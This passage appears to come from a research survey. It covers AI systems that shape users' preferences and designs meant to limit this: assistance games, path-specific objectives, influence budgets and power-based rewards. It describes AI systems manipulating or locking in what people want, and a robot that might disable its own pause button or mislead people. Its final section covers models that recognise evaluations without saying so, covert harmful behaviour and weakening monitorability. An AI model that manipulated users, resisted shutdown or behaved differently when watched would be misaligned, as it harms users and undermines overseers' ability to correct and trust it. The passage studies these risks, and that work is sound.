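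This claim has more theoretical support than the claims about harm and lost control, because it is a case of the stable forecasts described earlier. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain that retraining may not help because, once a system has changed what a person wants, she may sincerely ask for more of the same.

The claim depends on people moving towards the system's estimate and on the system learning only from people it has already influenced. People who reacted against the estimate would expose the mistake. Developers could see the difference if they kept records from before the system was introduced, or kept some users away from it. The direct evidence for AI systems changing what people want comes mostly from simulated users.

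It is also unclear whether to call the result a mistake. At 45%, the assistant is right about what its user likes and wrong only about what she would have liked without its influence. Someone has to decide whether those uninfluenced preferences still matter.

### When a system can change the values it should serve

Carroll and colleagues state this problem mathematically. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function R_θ, which scores everything the system might do, even when the person is in a different state of mind. The system's actions can change θ. Developers usually train a system to maximise a sum of rewards, but if θ can change, they also have to specify which θ's reward function to use.

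In one of their examples, a system decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them, scoring a day without them 10 and a day with them −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores a day with them 100 and a day without them −100. A day without them returns him to his original view. The table compares two policies over three days.

| Who does the scoring | Never show them | Always show them |
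|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these rows. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the first row, because users click on what they want at the time. Chatbots trained on people's ratings resemble the last row, because people rate a reply after it has influenced them. A system resembles the middle row if its developers first learn what a person wants and then train it to pursue that.

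Making the system plan less far ahead helps in some cases. In the first row, leaving Bob alone would score higher over two days, 20 to 0. But in the last row, influencing him scores higher even over a single day, 100 to 10. Planning further ahead can help too, because some influence benefits the system only in the short run. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but makes users trust the site less later.

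Scoring by Bob's original preferences looks safe only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he were already a believer when the developers learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and it would change him back if he later changed his mind on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even if he is miserable.

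Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she is glad and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob, although some would call nudging her paternalistic. No rule that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

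The numbers leave out facts that may matter, such as whether conspiracy theories are false or whether Diana chose to have a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that developers could elicit every relevant fact from people. They also assumed that the system starts with full information about a person's possible reward functions and how its actions change them. So even a perfect model of people would not determine which of their values the system should serve.

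Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. The most cautious one they propose allows a policy only if every possible version of the person does at least as well under it as they would if the system did nothing. For both Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes this test.

### Assistance games

Some designs try to make a system want to learn what people value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows θ, which in their game is a fixed number or list of numbers describing what she wants. Together they try to maximise

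E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the robot learned nothing from her choice, it would do best to make 50 of each, because that would be worth 50 and 90 of one kind would be worth 45 on average.

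Suppose she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, θ averages 1/6, so 90 staples are worth 75 on average. Seeing two paperclips also leads to an average of 75, and seeing one of each leads to 50. The robot therefore expects (75 + 50 + 75)/3, or about 67, so watching her adds about 17. A robot rewarded only for the number of staples would make 90 of them whatever she did, so it would gain nothing by watching.

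The person also has a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she thought only of her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 together, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot might then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each. When both play optimally, she does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

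Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned from demonstrations how much each place on a map was worth. They tested 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. An expert who tried only to do well during the demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A demonstrator who was trying to teach visited other good places too, and the robot did better on its own afterward.

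*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot learns from an action depends on the person's entire strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. A robot that assumes she is choosing only for herself will take one of each to mean that θ is exactly 0.5, and will be slightly wrong if she is teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal solution assumes the person and robot can agree on a strategy in advance, which real people and robots can't. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers methods for both sides to learn good strategies over many rounds without central direction, but real people may not follow them.

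The number of possible goals is also a problem. Most earlier experiments gave the person about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. When a robot serves several people, they may also try to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studied a game in which each person first shows the robot what she prefers, and the robot then tries to maximise everyone's total payoff. Someone who pretends to prefer another option has to choose it herself, which gives her less reason to lie.

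For the question of control, the most important limitation is that θ, which represents what the person wants, never changes, so a robot in this game can't gain anything by altering it. What real people want does change, and a robot built on this assumption could treat a change it had caused as evidence of what the person had wanted all along.

### Learning from people who are still learning

Assistance games assume that the person knows what she wants, but people often find out by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning, when the observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

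If a person learns well enough for her average loss from imperfect choices to shrink to zero over time, an observer can find out which option she likes best, for example by always guessing the one she chose last. In general, the observer can't learn anything more about her preferences from this assumption alone. A user who watches only thrillers may hate comedies or like them just as much, and seeing her choose more thrillers won't show which.

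The observer can learn more if she makes mistakes in a particular pattern. In a common model, called Boltzmann rationality, she chooses option a with a probability proportional to exp(βR(a)), where R(a) is how much she likes it and β is how consistently she chooses what she likes. Her frequencies then reveal how far apart her preferences are:

R(a) − R(b) = ln( P(a)/P(b) ) / β.

If she watches thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30%, and β is 1, the difference is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 2, the same record implies a difference of only 0.35, so the observer has to know how consistent she is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that counting her past choices works even while she is learning, as long as her idea of her own tastes improves fast enough. They acknowledge that real people don't follow the model exactly.

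If an operator follows the script on every call because of a threat, his record doesn't show how he would rank his other options. The record of the user who watches only thrillers has the same limitation.

The observer in this work never interferes, but a recommender system does, because it determines which films people get to try. A user who has never seen a documentary can't find out that she likes them, and the system may infer that she doesn't.

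### Removing the incentive to change preferences

Developers could let a system affect people's preferences but give it no reward for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" parts, such as political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A normal system chooses the action a that maximises

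E[ U(a, Zₐ) ],

where U is its total reward and Zₐ is what the delicate part becomes if it takes that action. Farquhar and colleagues replace this with

E[ U(a, Z_d) ],

where Z_d is what the delicate part would have become if the system had taken a default action d. The system then plans as if its choice couldn't affect the delicate part, so it has no reason to change it.

They illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, beside a river. A normal robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A robot with the new objective plans as if the person will stay where he is, so it has no reason to push him and takes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

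With the same method, the system wouldn't steer Bob toward conspiracy theories, because it would score them by the preferences he would have without its influence. It also wouldn't prompt Diana to get off the couch.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without making recommendations noticeably less accurate, but didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some. Removing the incentive to influence people is therefore enough only if they are reasonably resistant to accidental influence, which is hard to prove.

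Developers also have to estimate Z_d. Farquhar and colleagues note that for effects lasting more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the quantities the method needs. Developers have to simulate how preferences would have developed without the system, or make a simplifying assumption, such as that preferences would have stayed the same. The method therefore depends on knowing what people are like without the system's influence, and such knowledge is scarce in the records of a system that has already been influencing them.

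### Limiting how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so developers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. They think that the most cautious criterion of Carroll and colleagues would often recommend doing nothing. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

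Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] ),

where d is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(t) over time stays within a budget B and no single Δ(t) exceeds a limit δ.

Suppose that without the system a user would choose long films on 60% of evenings, and that B is 100 percentage points and δ is 10. A system that lowers the 60% to 55% and keeps it there uses up the budget B in 20 weeks. Even a small change eventually breaks the rule if it lasts, so the rule may be too strict for a system meant to teach people something.

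The rule is too weak in other ways. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, so the system could move the user from 60% to 50% in one week, then to 70% the next. The formula also compares averages. A system that tossed a coin and moved her to either 30% or 90% would leave her expected preference at 60%, so Δ would be zero. Comparing all possible outcomes and their probabilities would avoid this.

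Kanwal and Tran also propose that a system shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and that the person should approve of what happened when she looks back at the end. On its own, the approval constraint would allow the system to turn Bob into a believer, since he would then approve. A limit on influence might prevent that, so approval could work better when combined with such a limit.

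They leave the choice of distance measure, budget and baseline to others. For a tutoring system, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline, since a baseline of no teaching would count everything a student learned to care about as influence. A baseline of no intervention also works poorly for addiction, because the addiction would have continued without the system.

### Rewarding human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the problem of learning people's values by not trying to learn them. They reward a robot for increasing people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. Their measure of a person's power is

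W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)²,

where V(g) is the chance that she reaches goal g if she tries. (The exponent can vary, but they suggest 2.) If she can choose between two goals and is sure to reach either, W is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If she can choose between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two goals, there are four goals with a chance of 1/2 each. W is then log₂(4 × 1/4), or zero, so the robot has a reason to make her options more reliable.

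The formula for combining several people's power gives more weight to those who have least. Giving more power to someone who already has a choice between two options can't make up for taking away another person's last such choice.

In a small simulation, a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possibility. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

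A robot of this kind can't harm people by misjudging what they value, because it forms no beliefs about their values. But it still has to model what people can do and how well they make decisions, and mistakes in that model can cause harm. For example, it may give someone a dangerous tool because it overestimates how careful she will be. Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could give the robot convenient but inaccurate estimates of how people behave.

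The measure also gives every possible goal equal weight. A door to a woman's children adds no more to the measure than a door to a broom cupboard, if she can reach both equally reliably. Whoever chooses the list of goals could correct for this, but they would then have to judge what matters to people.

Heitzig and Potham identify other possible failures. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach more goals. While helping people, it might gain more power than it gave them, for example by making discoveries that only it could use. If it estimated that it was very helpful, it might disable its own pause button, because pausing it would leave people less able to reach their goals. They suggest penalties for some of these effects and call for independent testing of the whole approach.

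### When the AI system is the target

Developers who train and test AI systems also control them, so the behaviour they see may be adapted to the tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the abstract of the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). In an earlier test by the institute, described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. In a 2025 talk, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research reported that removing a model's awareness of being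 tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding such awareness reduced it (Hobbhahn 2025, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). Good behaviour in a test may therefore reveal as little about a model as an operator's conduct on a monitored call reveals about the operator. Developers can at least run the same model many times and vary the situation it appears to be in, which a supervisor can't do with an operator.
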